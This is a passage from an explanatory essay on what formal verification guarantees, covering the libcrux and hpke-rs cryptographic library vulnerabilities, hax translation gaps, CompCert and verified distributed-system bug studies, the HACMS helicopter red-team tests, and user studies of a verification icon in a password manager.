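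A reader should examine the theorem's statement rather than rely on a familiar name. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can attach the name of the Riemann hypothesis to some other statement, or redefine basic arithmetic so that a different theorem looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The audit found that the final theorem uses Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis, and Lean also accepted a version with the hypothesis written out in full.

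### The work of reading a theorem

Understanding a theorem's statement can take an expert days. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, told Murray and van Oorschot in 2018 that it had taken about a person-week to understand seL4's main theorem, and what it claims about the system, well enough to prepare two graduate lectures. This is one person's recollection, and teaching a theorem requires a deeper understanding than using it. Still, few of seL4's users have Pierce's training or a week to study the theorem.

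Authors can help readers check what a theorem says by putting its statement and definitions in one place. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026) describes a project that put its main theorems, and every definition they need beyond Mathlib, into a single 170-line file, less than a hundredth of the whole project.

For a mathematics paper written by AI, "checked in Lean" establishes that a particular formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, provided that the checks on the proof were sound. It does not establish that the paper states the same theorem, that its argument is right or that the result is new. When OpenAI released ten AI-written results in August 2026, a model found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model then wrote the Lean versions, so readers had two texts to compare. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026)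 holds that an auditor must also examine the informal account, the conditions of any theorems it borrows and its claims about earlier work. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites a paper whose estimate needs four additional derivatives, while the Lean result needs five. Lean had therefore not checked the paper's stronger claim, though that claim may still be correct. In *Aligning Information Theory and Formal Verification* (2026), an AI model used a weaker notion than the researchers intended in a main theorem, and they noticed only because they read the statement carefully. A reader can skip most of the formal proof, but has to read the final statement and the definitions behind it, and compare them with the theorem in the paper.

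## What went wrong in cryptographic libraries described as verified?

Cryptography suits formal verification because its algorithms have precise public standards and a single arithmetic mistake can expose a key. libcrux is a cryptographic library that the company Cryspen writes in Rust and has advertised as formally verified. In 2026 the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi described thirteen vulnerabilities, eleven of them new, in libcrux and in hpke-rs, another library that Cryspen maintains. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, places nine of them in unverified code and at least four inside the verification boundary, in specifications and proofs. (The paper calls the company CE Labs.)

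Two of libcrux's algorithms, defined in the US standards FIPS 203 and FIPS 204, are meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. The messaging app Signal uses libcrux's ML-KEM code. bshastry, a blogger who cross-checks such libraries, says that Signal has roughly 40 million daily users and that Microsoft's SymCrypt also uses libcrux. hpke-rs implements HPKE, a standard way to encrypt messages to someone's public key.

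Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) quotes claims from Cryspen's publicity that libcrux "has been formally verified" and offers "the highest level of assurance". An early description of the ML-KEM package, preserved in the software catalogue Lib.rs, was just as broad: "It is formally verified using hax and F*." The hax tool translates Rust into F*, a programming language with a built-in verifier.

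Cryspen had narrowed this wording before the dispute began. Cryspen's *libcrux-ml-kem* (2024) limits the claim for version 0.0.3 to certain kinds of arithmetic, serialization and high-level code in the portable implementation and the one for AVX2, a set of fast instructions on Intel-type processors. It also links to a file with more detail. The package includes a third implementation, for the NEON instructions on Arm processors, and a careful reader could have noticed that the claim omits it.

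Kobeissi has a commercial interest in the matter. Like Cryspen, Kobeissi's consultancy, Symbolic Software, offers formal verification, and in May 2026 it released hpke-ng, a direct rival to hpke-rs (Symbolic Software, 2026). This is a good reason to check how serious each finding is, which anyone can do because the code is public. Cryspen has fixed several of the faults.

### Nine faults in unverified code

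| Fault | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Versions of the ML-KEM code for different processors disagreed about byte order | Some Signal users could not decrypt messages |
| A substitute for a missing Arm instruction received the wrong arguments | Wrong keys and signatures on some Arm computers |
| hpke-rs counted messages in 32 bits | The counter returns to zero after about 4.3 billion messages |
| hpke-rs did not reject a shared secret made up entirely of zeros | An attacker can make session keys predictable |
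| A decryption error stopped the whole program | One malformed message causes a crash |
| Key generation for Ed25519 signatures fixed five bits too early | Keys have 251 unpredictable bits instead of 256, which is still secure |
| The ECDSA signature code accepted two forms of every signature | Trouble for systems such as Bitcoin that need a single form |
| The ML-DSA verifier used a size limit about twice the right one | It accepts signatures that other libraries reject |
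| The ML-DSA verifier did not check the last of a series of counts | It accepts malformed signatures |

The byte-order fault did the most visible damage. A number too large for one byte takes up several, and programs have to agree on which byte comes first. One program may store 1,000, which is 3 × 256 + 232, as 232 followed by 3. A program that expects the opposite order will read 59,395. The faulty code was in an interface that Signal uses in its post-quantum ratchet, the part of its protocol that keeps renewing the encryption keys. Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt* reports that decryption failed for users of several operating systems until a fix arrived. A test that used the same version at both ends would probably have passed, just as lean-zip's round-trip theorem would allow a reversed checksum.

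In November 2025 Filippo Valsorda reported a separate fault in libcrux, on some Arm processors. The same seed produced different ML-DSA keys and signatures on a Linux computer with an Ampere processor and on an Apple computer. The code used an instruction that speeds up the hash function SHA-3, and some Arm processors lack it. Cryspen had written a replacement for those processors, but it passed on the wrong arguments and corrupted the hashes. GitLab's *GHSA-2cgv-28vr-rv6j* (2025) describes this code as an "unverified fallback" and lists incorrect shared secrets among the results. The proofs assumed the behaviour of the instruction and did not cover its replacement.

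hpke-rs uses a counter to give each message a nonce, a number the sender must never reuse with the same key. Reuse can let an attacker read or forge messages. The developers had included a check, but it compared the 32-bit counter with a limit near 2<sup>96</sup>, which the counter can never reach. In a debug build, Rust stops the program when the counter overflows, but in the release builds that people run, the counter silently restarts at zero.

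Nobody had verified the code containing this counter. hax requires a proof that the result of every ordinary addition cannot overflow, so a proof covering the counter would have exposed the fault. Symbolic Software therefore undersold formal verification when it wrote that bugs like these "are not the kinds of bugs that formal verification is designed to catch".

libcrux also checked a size limit in ML-DSA incorrectly. A signature contains a list of numbers, and in the smallest version of ML-DSA the absolute value of each must be below 130,994. libcrux compared them with 262,066 instead. The signature format can't represent absolute values above 131,072, so this check never rejected a signature. An honest signer never exceeds the proper limit, but a dishonest one could create a signature that libcrux accepts and other software rejects. GitLab's *libcrux-ml-dsa* confirms both verifier faults,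 which Cryspen fixed in March 2026.

### Four faults in specifications and proofs

Bhargavan had written that nobody had found bugs in Cryspen's verified code. In response, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) reported three faults in it. The easiest to follow is a wrong rounding constant. Bhargavan's reply comes below.

To keep its messages short, ML-KEM compresses numbers between 0 and 3,328 into d bits. Decompression multiplies the stored number x by 3,329 / 2<sup>d</sup> and rounds to the nearest whole number. Integer division rounds down, so a program has to add half the divisor first:

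*decompress(x) = (3,329x + 2<sup>d−1</sup>) / 2<sup>d</sup>, rounded down*

Cryspen's specification for decompression added 1,664 instead of 2<sup>d−1</sup>. The number 1,664 is right for compression, which divides by 3,329, and somebody apparently copied it from there. For d = 4 and x = 1, the standard gives 3,337 / 16, which rounds down to 208, while the specification gives 4,993 / 16, which rounds down to 312.

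Symbolic Software states that the two formulas disagree on every input for all five values of d that ML-KEM uses. This is true when d is 1, 4, 5 or 10. When d is 11, they agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs, including zero, but the specification is still wrong for the other 640.

libcrux's Rust code uses the correct formula, so no program decompressed anything incorrectly. Symbolic Software argued that finished proofs would have shown the code to be correct "against the wrong mathematical definition". They could not have done so. The code returns 208 where the specification requires 312, so a sound checker would have rejected the proof and somebody would have found the mistake. The wrong constant had been there since August 2024 because Cryspen's build accepted that proof without checking it.

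The same first version of the specification contained another error. ML-KEM represents polynomials in two forms, one for fast multiplication and one for ordinary use. The specification of encryption added a polynomial in the first form to polynomials in the second without converting it, so the sum was meaningless. The Rust code performs the conversion, and a comment beside it describes the step correctly.

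The third fault is a proof that relied on a false lemma (an intermediate theorem). The lemma was about a libcrux function that unpacks 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4,095, but it stated that each result fits in a single bit, so it could only be 0 or 1. The developer had probably copied the lemma for one-bit numbers and forgotten to change the limit. The main theorem that the proof was meant to establish gives the correct limit of 12 bits and is true.

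Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) later reported another fault, in the definition of multiplication that the proofs about ML-DSA's AVX2 code use. The definition takes two numbers, x and y, but returns x times x, so 3 times 4 is 9. Under one of the same file's axioms about multiplication, multiplying by a power of two is the same as shifting bits to the left, so 3 times 4 is 12. Together, the definition and the axiom imply that 9 equals 12, a contradiction from which any statement can be proved.

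Symbolic Software concluded that F* would accept incorrect code as correct. The risk is probably smaller than this suggests, because Cryspen's developers had hidden the faulty definition from F*'s solver. A proof that uses only the axioms is about ordinary multiplication, which is what the processor performs, but it could go wrong if it also used the hidden definition. The running code never uses that definition, so the fault did not affect anybody's signatures.

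### Which proofs did anyone run?

F* lets developers "admit" a proof, which makes it accept the statement without checking the argument, much as Lean does with "sorry". Some of libcrux's proofs take a long time to check, so Cryspen's build files listed their modules as slow and admitted them by default. The false lemma about 12-bit numbers was in one of these modules. The program that constructed its proof also had a shortcut that approved everything whenever F* was not checking fully.

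A developer could turn on the full check by changing one setting, but Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no script or automatic test that did so. Cryspen's table of verification results listed the module as fully verified for run-time safety and correctness, but a comment at the top of the file gave its status as "Lax", F*'s term for skipping the proofs.

*RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, flyingpenguin's commentary on Kobeissi's paper, reports that 58.4% of deployed ML-KEM code has proofs that are actually checked, and that none of the NEON version does. Users can't tell from such a percentage which operations the proofs cover. In ML-DSA, Symbolic Software counted 27 modules marked for verification, mostly arithmetic and encoding. Cryspen's build admitted the top-level code for generating keys, signing and verifying signatures, meaning that it assumed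 this code was correct without proof. A proof about the arithmetic could therefore be sound while the code that decides whether to accept a signature used the wrong limit.

### Cryspen's reply

Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied a week after Kobeissi's first post. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), he wrote that using formal verification on code "does not mean that it will not have any bugs". Like Gerwin Klein of the seL4 project, he argued that a proof lets testers and reviewers concentrate on the code it does not cover. In his experience over the past decade, bugs have repeatedly turned up in wrappers, platform code and interfaces, while large verified components have stayed free of them.

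The evidence comes mainly from HACL*, an older library that Firefox and Linux use. Its developers wrote 245,000 lines of verified F* code, from which they generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly. Another 1,800 lines of C are unverified. Twice in nine years, the developers found that they had proved code correct against a specification that contained errors, and they had to change both the code and the proofs. More often, users found bugs in the small unverified part, for instance in how it handled byte order on computers that the developers didn't test.

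Bhargavan also pointed out that libcrux was still a pre-release library and that Cryspen had not yet verified all of its code. He took the blame for the Arm fault, which he had introduced in code that his own test machines never ran. He wrote that users also have to trust hax, F*, the Rust compiler and the system libraries, and should ask Cryspen whether the library is mature enough for them. Cryspen had begun to revise its documentation that week.

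This fairly answers anyone who takes the nine faults in unverified code as evidence against formal verification. It answers the complaint about advertising less well, because a customer who read only that the library "has been formally verified" had no reason to ask about wrappers. Bhargavan also did not mention hpke-rs, where Kobeissi had found the nonce reuse and the missing check for zeros.

The reply could not address the four faults in specifications and proofs, because Kobeissi had not yet published them. Two of its statements are hard to reconcile with what followed. Bhargavan wrote that every proposed change "must reverify all the code before being merged", but the build files that Symbolic Software examined admitted many modules, meaning that F* accepted them without checking their full proofs. He also wrote that no bugs had been found in the verified code. If "code" means the Rust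 that people run, the thirteen findings do not contradict this claim, since none is a wrong result from code whose full proof F* had checked. If "code" includes the specification and the proofs, the claim was already false when he wrote it.

Kobeissi's count of four is also ambiguous. If the verification boundary is where machine-checked proofs stop, a lemma that F* never checked is outside it. The lemma is inside only according to Cryspen's table of results, and the main error in that case was that the table put the boundary in the wrong place.

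Symbolic Software also objected to Cryspen's conduct. It reported that Cryspen blocked its account, closed its proposed fixes and then merged copies of them under the chief executive's name. An advisory from Cryspen (2026), dated 12 February, credits Kobeissi with first reporting two of the issues, and Symbolic Software itself says the ML-DSA fixes in March also gave credit. That month, Symbolic Software's *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026) extended the criticism to Cryspen's software for TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic.

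Tests of the running code have mostly favoured Cryspen. In March Kobeissi's company ran a new test suite on 15 widely deployed post-quantum implementations and reported two departures from the standards and no security vulnerabilities (Symbolic Software, 2026). libcrux passed. bshastry compared libcrux's ML-KEM code with that in two other libraries 77.7 million times and found no differences in the results. Those comparisons reached only about 60% of the lines in libcrux's ML-KEM files, largely because they tested one of the three key sizes. Neither test could have found the wrong rounding constant, because it exists only in the specification.

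RustSec's *Signature Verification on AVX2 Platforms Mishandles Edge Case* (2026) reports that the AVX2 version of Cryspen's ML-DSA code could accept an invalid signature if an attacker had also created the verification key. RustSec, a database of faults in Rust packages, rates the problem as high severity. A related notice, RustSec's *AVX2 Implementation Did Not Fully Reduce Intermediate Values* (2026), concerns a discrepancy with no known trigger through the library's public functions. Cryspen fixed both in version 0.0.9. Neither notice indicates whether Cryspen counted the affected code as verified.

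### Amazon's verified library

Kobeissi compared Cryspen's libraries with the verified parts of the cryptographic library of Amazon Web Services (AWS) and found the same five types of failure in both: instructions that behave differently from their model, missing checks in the code that calls verified functions, specifications that omit a needed property, mistakes in the code that joins verified pieces together, and errors in the specifications or proofs.

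The two projects managed them differently. According to Red Sky Alliance's summary, Amazon's developers automatically rerun their proofs with every code change and keep machine-readable records of what they have verified and for which processors. In its project description, AWS claims only that its proofs cover "portions of AWS libcrypto". It also lists the tools for each type of processor and explains how to rerun the proofs.

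Stating a proof's scope clearly doesn't make the theorem stronger. *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody* describes proofs about Amazon's cryptographic library made with a tool called SAW, which can handle only loops that run a limited number of times. The team therefore ran the proofs on inputs of fixed sizes, chosen to exercise every branch of the code. A proof about hashing a 100-byte message doesn't guarantee that the code will hash a 101-byte message correctly. Covering every branch gives good reason to expect that it will, but that is the kind of argument used in testing. An F* proof with a loop invariant can cover every length, provided someone runs the proof through the checker.

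### Does hax translate Rust faithfully?

Rerunning every proof would still leave the translation from Rust to F* unproved. hax makes this translation in 35 steps, and F* then checks proofs about the result, using a library of facts about Rust's basic operations. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, April 2026) argues that the F* version can differ from the Rust program or leave out something that matters for security. Kobeissi wrote five short programs to demonstrate this, which are not faults in libcrux. All five compile, pass ordinary tests, and go through hax without a warning.

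Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* gives the results of running F* on all five. It fully accepted three:

- In a program for Ed25519 signatures, a developer sets a certain bit to 1 and then writes an "assume" statement that the bit is 0. F* takes the assumption as an axiom, which contradicts the code, and every later property becomes provable.
- A program for ML-KEM is correct as long as its inputs stay within stated limits. If a caller exceeds them, the F* model has the program stop, as a debug build does. A release build carries on with a wrong number.
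- A program for the cipher ChaCha20 rotates the bits of numbers by set amounts. F*'s library declares that a rotation function exists, but contains no facts about what it computes.

These demonstrations are not equally serious. Nearly every proof tool has some equivalent of "assume", which a reviewer can search for, although a tool could reasonably warn about it. The ML-KEM program shows what happens when a precondition isn't met. A verified caller would have to prove that it meets the precondition, so the danger comes from unverified callers.

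Kobeissi adds that a version of the ChaCha20 program with every rotation off by one would pass in the same way. It would pass only if nobody had specified the right output. If the specification called for a rotation by 16 and the program rotated by 15, F* could not prove the two equal, and the proof would fail.

The other two programs contain loops that repeat until they find an acceptable random value, as ML-DSA and ML-KEM both do. Unless the developer adds an annotation showing that such a loop ends, hax supplies a default that prevents F* from proving anything useful about it. F* did not accept these two programs in full. Kobeissi attributes this to an unrelated limitation and points out that projects using hax commonly admit such modules. Here too, the weakness does harm only when people count an unchecked module as verified.

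Kobeissi told hax's maintainers about the loop default before publication and described the fix as a one-line change. Fixing some of the other gaps would require hax to start from a later stage of Rust's compilation, like Aeneas, the tool used for the SymCrypt proofs. Kobeissi also confirmed that hax works as promised for functions with simple bounded loops and precise specifications. Bhargavan's February article had already listed hax among the things that users must trust, but it did not address the specific gaps Kobeissi found.

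Proofs about machine code avoid this kind of translation. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) reports that AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of Signal's own library, including the secrecy of its post-quantum handshake, from the instructions that Arm processors execute. Lean's kernel checked about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor definitions that people have to trust. Users of this result don't have to trust hax or a Rust compiler. But whether Signal's protocol is secure is a different question from whether an ML-KEM implementation follows FIPS 203, so the result doesn't settle the dispute about libcrux.

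### A verified protocol that leaked its secret

A 2025 case involving Line-Point Zero-Knowledge (LPZK) had worse consequences for the code itself. LPZK is a protocol in which a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the witness, the secret information that proves it. An honest prover should always be able to convince the verifier of a true statement (completeness), a dishonest prover should not be able to convince the verifier of a false one (soundness), and the verifier should learn nothing beyond the truth of the statement (zero knowledge). Soundness here is a property of the protocol, unrelated to the soundness of a proof checker.

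In 2023 Dittmer, Eldefrawy and colleagues published an implementation with machine-checked proofs of all three properties. They wrote it in EasyCrypt, a proof assistant for cryptography, and compiled it into OCaml code that they described as high-assurance. Oechsner, Pereira and Scholl re-examined it in *Who Verifies the Verifiers?* (2025). Pereira was on the original team.

Researchers found that the zero-knowledge protocol's soundness proof was faulty, and demonstrated an attack that makes an honest verifier accept false statements. They also found that the EasyCrypt definition of zero knowledge was inadequate for this type of protocol, so the verifier could recover the witness. Both guarantees that people use such a protocol for had failed, even though EasyCrypt had accepted the proofs. The 2022 mathematical paper on which the EasyCrypt work drew also has a gap in its proof of zero knowledge.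 On one reading of the protocol, that gap could let a malicious verifier learn the witness.

LPZK's OCaml code was generated from its EasyCrypt model, so the faults reached the running program. Because the code necessarily agreed with the model, people found the mistakes only when they reread the model and the proofs. Cryspen's developers, by contrast, had written their Rust code separately from the specification and rounded correctly where the specification was wrong, so a full check would have exposed the disagreement.

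## Do verified systems fail less often?

The faults in libcrux and LPZK show that verified software can fail, but not whether it fails less often than other software. To find out, researchers have to look for bugs in both kinds, or attack a system before and after it is rebuilt on verified parts, and few have done either.

### Random tests of compilers

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested eleven compilers with Csmith, a tool they wrote to generate random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the output. If one compiler's version printed a different answer from the rest, that compiler probably had a bug. This method works only for programs with a single correct answer, so Csmith had to avoid 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as overflowing a signed integer, for which the C standard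 doesn't specify a result.

Over three years the team reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One version of GCC, which came with Ubuntu Linux, compiled a comparison incorrectly, so the resulting program treated 1 as greater than 255.

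CompCert had bugs too. Six in its front end, which nobody had proved correct, produced wrong code. In one case the compiled program treated −1 as greater than a value that could only be 0 or 1. Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal definition of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the limit on a 16-bit number inside an instruction. CompCert generated an instruction containing −44,432, below the minimum of −32,768, but the assembler rejected it, so no faulty program resulted. There were also a handful of crashes.

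Yang and colleagues were impressed to find no bugs in CompCert's middle end, the part that optimises the program, whereas 49 of the 79 bugs in GCC were in its middle end. They had tuned Csmith to target middle ends and used about six years of processor time to test CompCert, so this was a severe test of the proved code. CompCert's main developer responded to the front-end bugs partly by extending the proofs to cover more of that code. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could not find wrong-code errors.

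The comparison still favours CompCert somewhat, because CompCert optimises less than GCC and so has fewer places for such bugs. Csmith also did not generate programs with floating-point numbers, strings, recursion or function pointers.

Later work did find faults in the proved code, although Monniaux and Boulmé's inventory lists none there. Böhme (2024), in *Guarantees in Software Security*, describes two that Kang and colleagues discovered. One was in CompCert's value analysis, which works out what values a variable can have. Its specification missed a case that can arise when a program has several source files. The other was in a helper function whose proof relied on a false axiom.

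### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several computers, which follow a protocol to keep their copies of the data consistent even if messages go missing or a computer crashes. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs by reading the code and running it with a tool that duplicated network messages, interrupted disk writes and produced false system errors.

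| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interface code between the proved program and the network, disk or operating system | 11 | Verdi erased its saved data before it had safely written the new copy, so a crash in between lost the data |
| Specifications | 2 | A check in a sample Chapar program tested the wrong variable and could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported a program as verified if the prover had crashed |

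Nine of the 11 interface bugs could make a server crash or hang. The five bugs outside the interface did not make the existing servers misbehave, but they could have let a faulty program pass verification. The build-tool bug was especially dangerous because IronFleet's package included incompatible libraries that made the prover crash. A developer could then have received a successful result for a program that asserted something false.

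Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in verified systems and found none in the protocols. They also sampled a year of bug reports for four unverified systems, most of them widely used, and found 12 protocol bugs, at least one in each. Their explanation is that a verified protocol can go wrong only if the code has a mistake and the specification or the verifier has a matching one.

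They warn against comparing the bug counts directly, because the unverified systems have more features and far more users, and the reports came from those users rather than from a deliberate search. Only about 2% of the 555 reports in the sample were protocol bugs, while 390 were about data storage and management tools. A proof that covered only the protocol would have left nearly all of the reported bugs in place, although protocol bugs may be among the more harmful.

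One of the 11 interface bugs is hard to classify. When a Verdi server that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up, it could make the leading server run out of stack memory and crash. The function that crashed came from proved code, but Fonseca and colleagues attribute the bug to the surrounding runtime because Verdi's proofs did not cover memory use. That attribution is reasonable given what was proved, though an operator would still have seen verified code crash.

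In a mailing-list message, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, the software engineer Derek Jones (2017) argued that researchers should compare verified systems with systems checked by other techniques, and ask which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources. This is a serious objection, because seL4's proofs took about ten times as much work as its design and implementation, and a team that put as much work into testing would also find many bugs.

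A formal specification of a protocol does not protect the programs that implement it unless somebody proves that they match it. In 2026 Antithesis, which sells software testing, described bugs in implementations of Raft, the protocol that Verdi also uses. Raft's core has a formal specification, but the programmers had not proved that these implementations matched it. Antithesis thinks there would have been vastly more bugs without the specification, which is plausible, but it did not measure this.

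### Attacks on a helicopter

From 2012 to 2017 the US defence research agency DARPA ran a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). It hired professional attackers, the Red Team, to break into vehicles before and after researchers rebuilt their software. One vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, reports that the Red Team compromised the original version within an hour. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, states that the attackers could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere they liked.

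The helicopter has a flight computer, which controls its movement, and a mission computer, which communicates with the ground and runs the camera. Boeing's engineers rebuilt the mission computer's software on seL4. They left the camera software in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) running ordinary Linux, where they expected attackers to find weaknesses. seL4 was meant to isolate that virtual machine from everything else.

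The Red Team had six weeks and full access to the source code. DARPA's *HACMS* reports that the team's first attempts failed, so the programme gave it control of the camera's virtual machine. From there the attackers could interfere with the camera and crash their own process, but they could not reach other parts of the system or disrupt the flight. Big Think reports that the helicopter detected the crash and restarted the process.

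In February 2017 the team repeated the test in the air with a safety pilot on board, using attacks from malicious camera software and an infected USB device. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect the helicopter's safe operation.

In one Red Team report, *The Fracture Project* (2017), Draper Laboratory credits the builders with "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack" but adds that vulnerabilities remained at the end. Cofer and colleagues quote another Red Team report, which found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or breaches of isolation in the final verified components. The two statements are compatible because the first is about whole vehicles and the second only about their verified parts.

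Several features of the test made it easier to pass. The programme excluded radio jamming. It also assumed that the hardware was correct (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017, *The HACMS program*) and ruled out of scope some of the vulnerabilities that the Red Team found. The attackers, whom Cofer and colleagues call "friendly adversaries", judged the builders' work in the final assessment after years of reporting problems so that the builders could fix them before the next round.

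It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from proofs. The builders divided the software into isolated parts, authenticated commands, and rewrote important components in Ivory, a language that prevents memory errors. The Red Team had hijacked the programme's original quadcopter partly through its unencrypted radio link, which ordinary encryption would have protected. The helicopter's flight computer still ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system with no such proof, and Klein and colleagues state that they had not proved the whole system secure. HACMS is good evidence for a design built around a small verified kernel, but weaker evidence for the proof itself, because nobody tried the same design with a carefully tested but unverified kernel.

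DARPA (2025) wrote in April that the system "has yet to be successfully hacked". Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that attackers at the hacker conference DEF CON got into the quadcopter's camera software but could not reach its controls from there. The strength of this evidence depends on how many skilled people have tried to hack the system and for how long, and DARPA does not give those figures.

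### How far the evidence goes

In all these studies, the proved parts did well and most of the problems were elsewhere. Tests in 2026 had similar results. AI-driven fuzzing of lean-zip found bugs only outside what its theorems covered, and none of the thirteen libcrux vulnerabilities involved a wrong result from code with a full proof checked by F*.

But the studies cover one compiler, three prototypes and a few vehicles. seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C, and the verified distributed systems had between 20,000 and 54,000 lines each, compared with 374,000 for Cassandra, the largest of the unverified ones. Small programs are easier to get right by any method. The teams were also unusually skilled, and people willing to spend years on a proof probably design and test more carefully. Randomly assigning comparable teams to verify or test the same program on equal budgets would separate these effects,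 but no researcher has done this.

The failure record can look much worse when different systems are chosen. Böhme describes Sancus and VRASED, two designs for protecting sensitive code on small devices, both presented as provably secure. Bognar and colleagues attacked them successfully, using seven attacker abilities that the formal models did not include. The evidence suggests that proofs greatly reduce the errors they cover, but it does not establish how often verified systems as a whole fail.

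### Adding up the chances

Simple arithmetic shows why both can be true. A verified system can fail to do what people want only if at least one of the five conditions behind its guarantee is false:

*P(failure) ≤ P(A is false) + P(M is wrong) + P(S is wrong) + P(K accepted a false proof) + P(another system is running)*

The sum is an upper limit because it counts a case twice when two conditions are false together, and because a false condition may do no harm. The limit holds whether or not the conditions are independent.

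The following figures are invented. Each is the chance that a program has a particular fault.

| Fault | Without a proof | With a proof |
|---|---|---|
| The code does not meet its specification | 20% | 0.01% |
| An assumption is false | 1% | 1% |
| The real machine differs from the one developers had in mind | 1% | 1% |
| The specification is not what people want | 3% | 3% |
| A different version is running | 0.5% | 0.5% |
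| **Upper limit on the chance of failure** | **25.5%** | **5.51%** |

With a proof, the first fault can occur only if the checker accepted a false proof, so the largest term almost disappears. The proof doesn't reduce the other terms, so the total falls by a factor of less than five. Making the checker ten times as reliable would lower the total only to 5.501%, while halving the chance of a wrong specification would lower it to 4.01%.

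The benefit is smaller still for a program that relies on a lot of unproved code, since the proof assumes that this code works. If the chance of a false assumption were 15% instead of 1%, the proof would remove the same fault as before but lower the limit only by about half, from 39.5% to 19.51%.

### The probability of perfection

Bev Littlewood and John Rushby, who study the reliability of critical software, proposed a way to use such figures. They call a program perfect if it will never fail in use. Nobody can be certain that a program is perfect, but a proof can be evidence that it probably is. In the example above, the verified program has at most a 5.51% chance of being imperfect.

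This differs from an ordinary failure rate. Suppose tests show that another program fails on one in 1,000 demands (occasions when it has to act). Over 10,000 demands, it is almost certain to fail at least once. The verified program has at most a 5.51% chance of ever failing, whether it faces 10,000 demands or ten billion. This can be more useful assurance than any test could provide for systems that have to work for very long periods, such as aircraft controls.

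Littlewood and Rushby also applied the idea to systems with a backup, such as the equipment that shuts down a nuclear reactor. If two programs each fail on one demand in 1,000, an engineer can't multiply the rates to get one in a million, because the same demands may be difficult for both. In the worst case, both programs fail on the same demands. But if the backup is perfect, it doesn't fail on the difficult demands either. An engineer can therefore multiply the main program's failure rate by the chance that the backup is imperfect. With the figures above, both would fail on at most about one demand in 18,000.

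This calculation is valid only if the doubts about the two programs are unrelated. If engineers wrote both programs from the same mistaken requirements, both could be wrong together. This possibility is significant because, in the invented example, a wrong specification accounts for more than half of the remaining doubt about the verified program.

The main objection to these methods is that nobody has the data to estimate the numbers they require. Observing that a program has not failed yet does not show that it never will, and there are too few similar systems to estimate a rate. Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in three verified systems, but even if 60% of such systems had protocol bugs, three chosen at random would all be free of them about 6% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of systems have such bugs, researchers would need 299 comparable systems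 with none, and a search thorough enough to find any that existed. In practice the numbers are expert judgements, so a result such as 5.51% looks much more precise than it is.

An engineer can still use the sum to decide what to test, because that requires knowing only roughly which terms are largest. Fonseca and colleagues applied this principle in a set of tests for the interfaces, specifications and tools around the proved code, but not the proved code itself. The tests detect 13 of the 16 bugs the researchers had already found.

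## What do ordinary users take the words to mean?

Signal's users run partly verified code every day, and most of them have probably never come across the phrase "formally verified". *Exploring Usable Security to Improve the Impact of Formal Verification* (Carreira, Mendes and colleagues, 2021) reported that nobody had studied how verification affects users of verified products. A 2025 review of 114 studies of how experts explain security to the public found none about formal verification, according to Carreira's doctoral thesis proposal, *The Limits of Education in Driving Adoption of Security Technologies* (2026). The direct evidence comes from one small set of interviews and one survey, both about password managers.

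### An icon in a password manager

Carreira, Ferreira and Mendes (2025), in *Are Users More Willing to Use Formally Verified Password Managers?*, modified the browser extension of the password manager Bitwarden. They added short explanations of formal verification and a green icon that marked features as verified. The icon appeared beside the encrypted vault of stored passwords, the box for the primary password that opens it, the password generator and the clipboard settings. The prototype had no verified features, and the researchers told participants only that some features were unfinished.

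Fifteen people from the researchers' own networks carried out everyday tasks in a password manager and then answered questions. Ten of them used the version with the icon. Asked what the icon symbolised, five of the ten mentioned formal verification, and the other five gave answers about security, such as that the passwords were safe. Six of the ten named the generator and the storage as the verified features, three thought the whole password manager was verified, and one could not say. Asked why, one participant answered, "I saw the icon in several places".

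That is a natural inference when four of the main features carry the same icon. The design may also have encouraged the answers about security. The researchers chose green because people in English-speaking cultures associate it with safety, and they conceded that their explanation may have led participants to confuse verification with security. Ten people are too few to show how common either mistake is. The sample was not random, and even if it had been, three out of ten would be compatible with a true share from about 7% to 65%.

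### "Mathematically correct"

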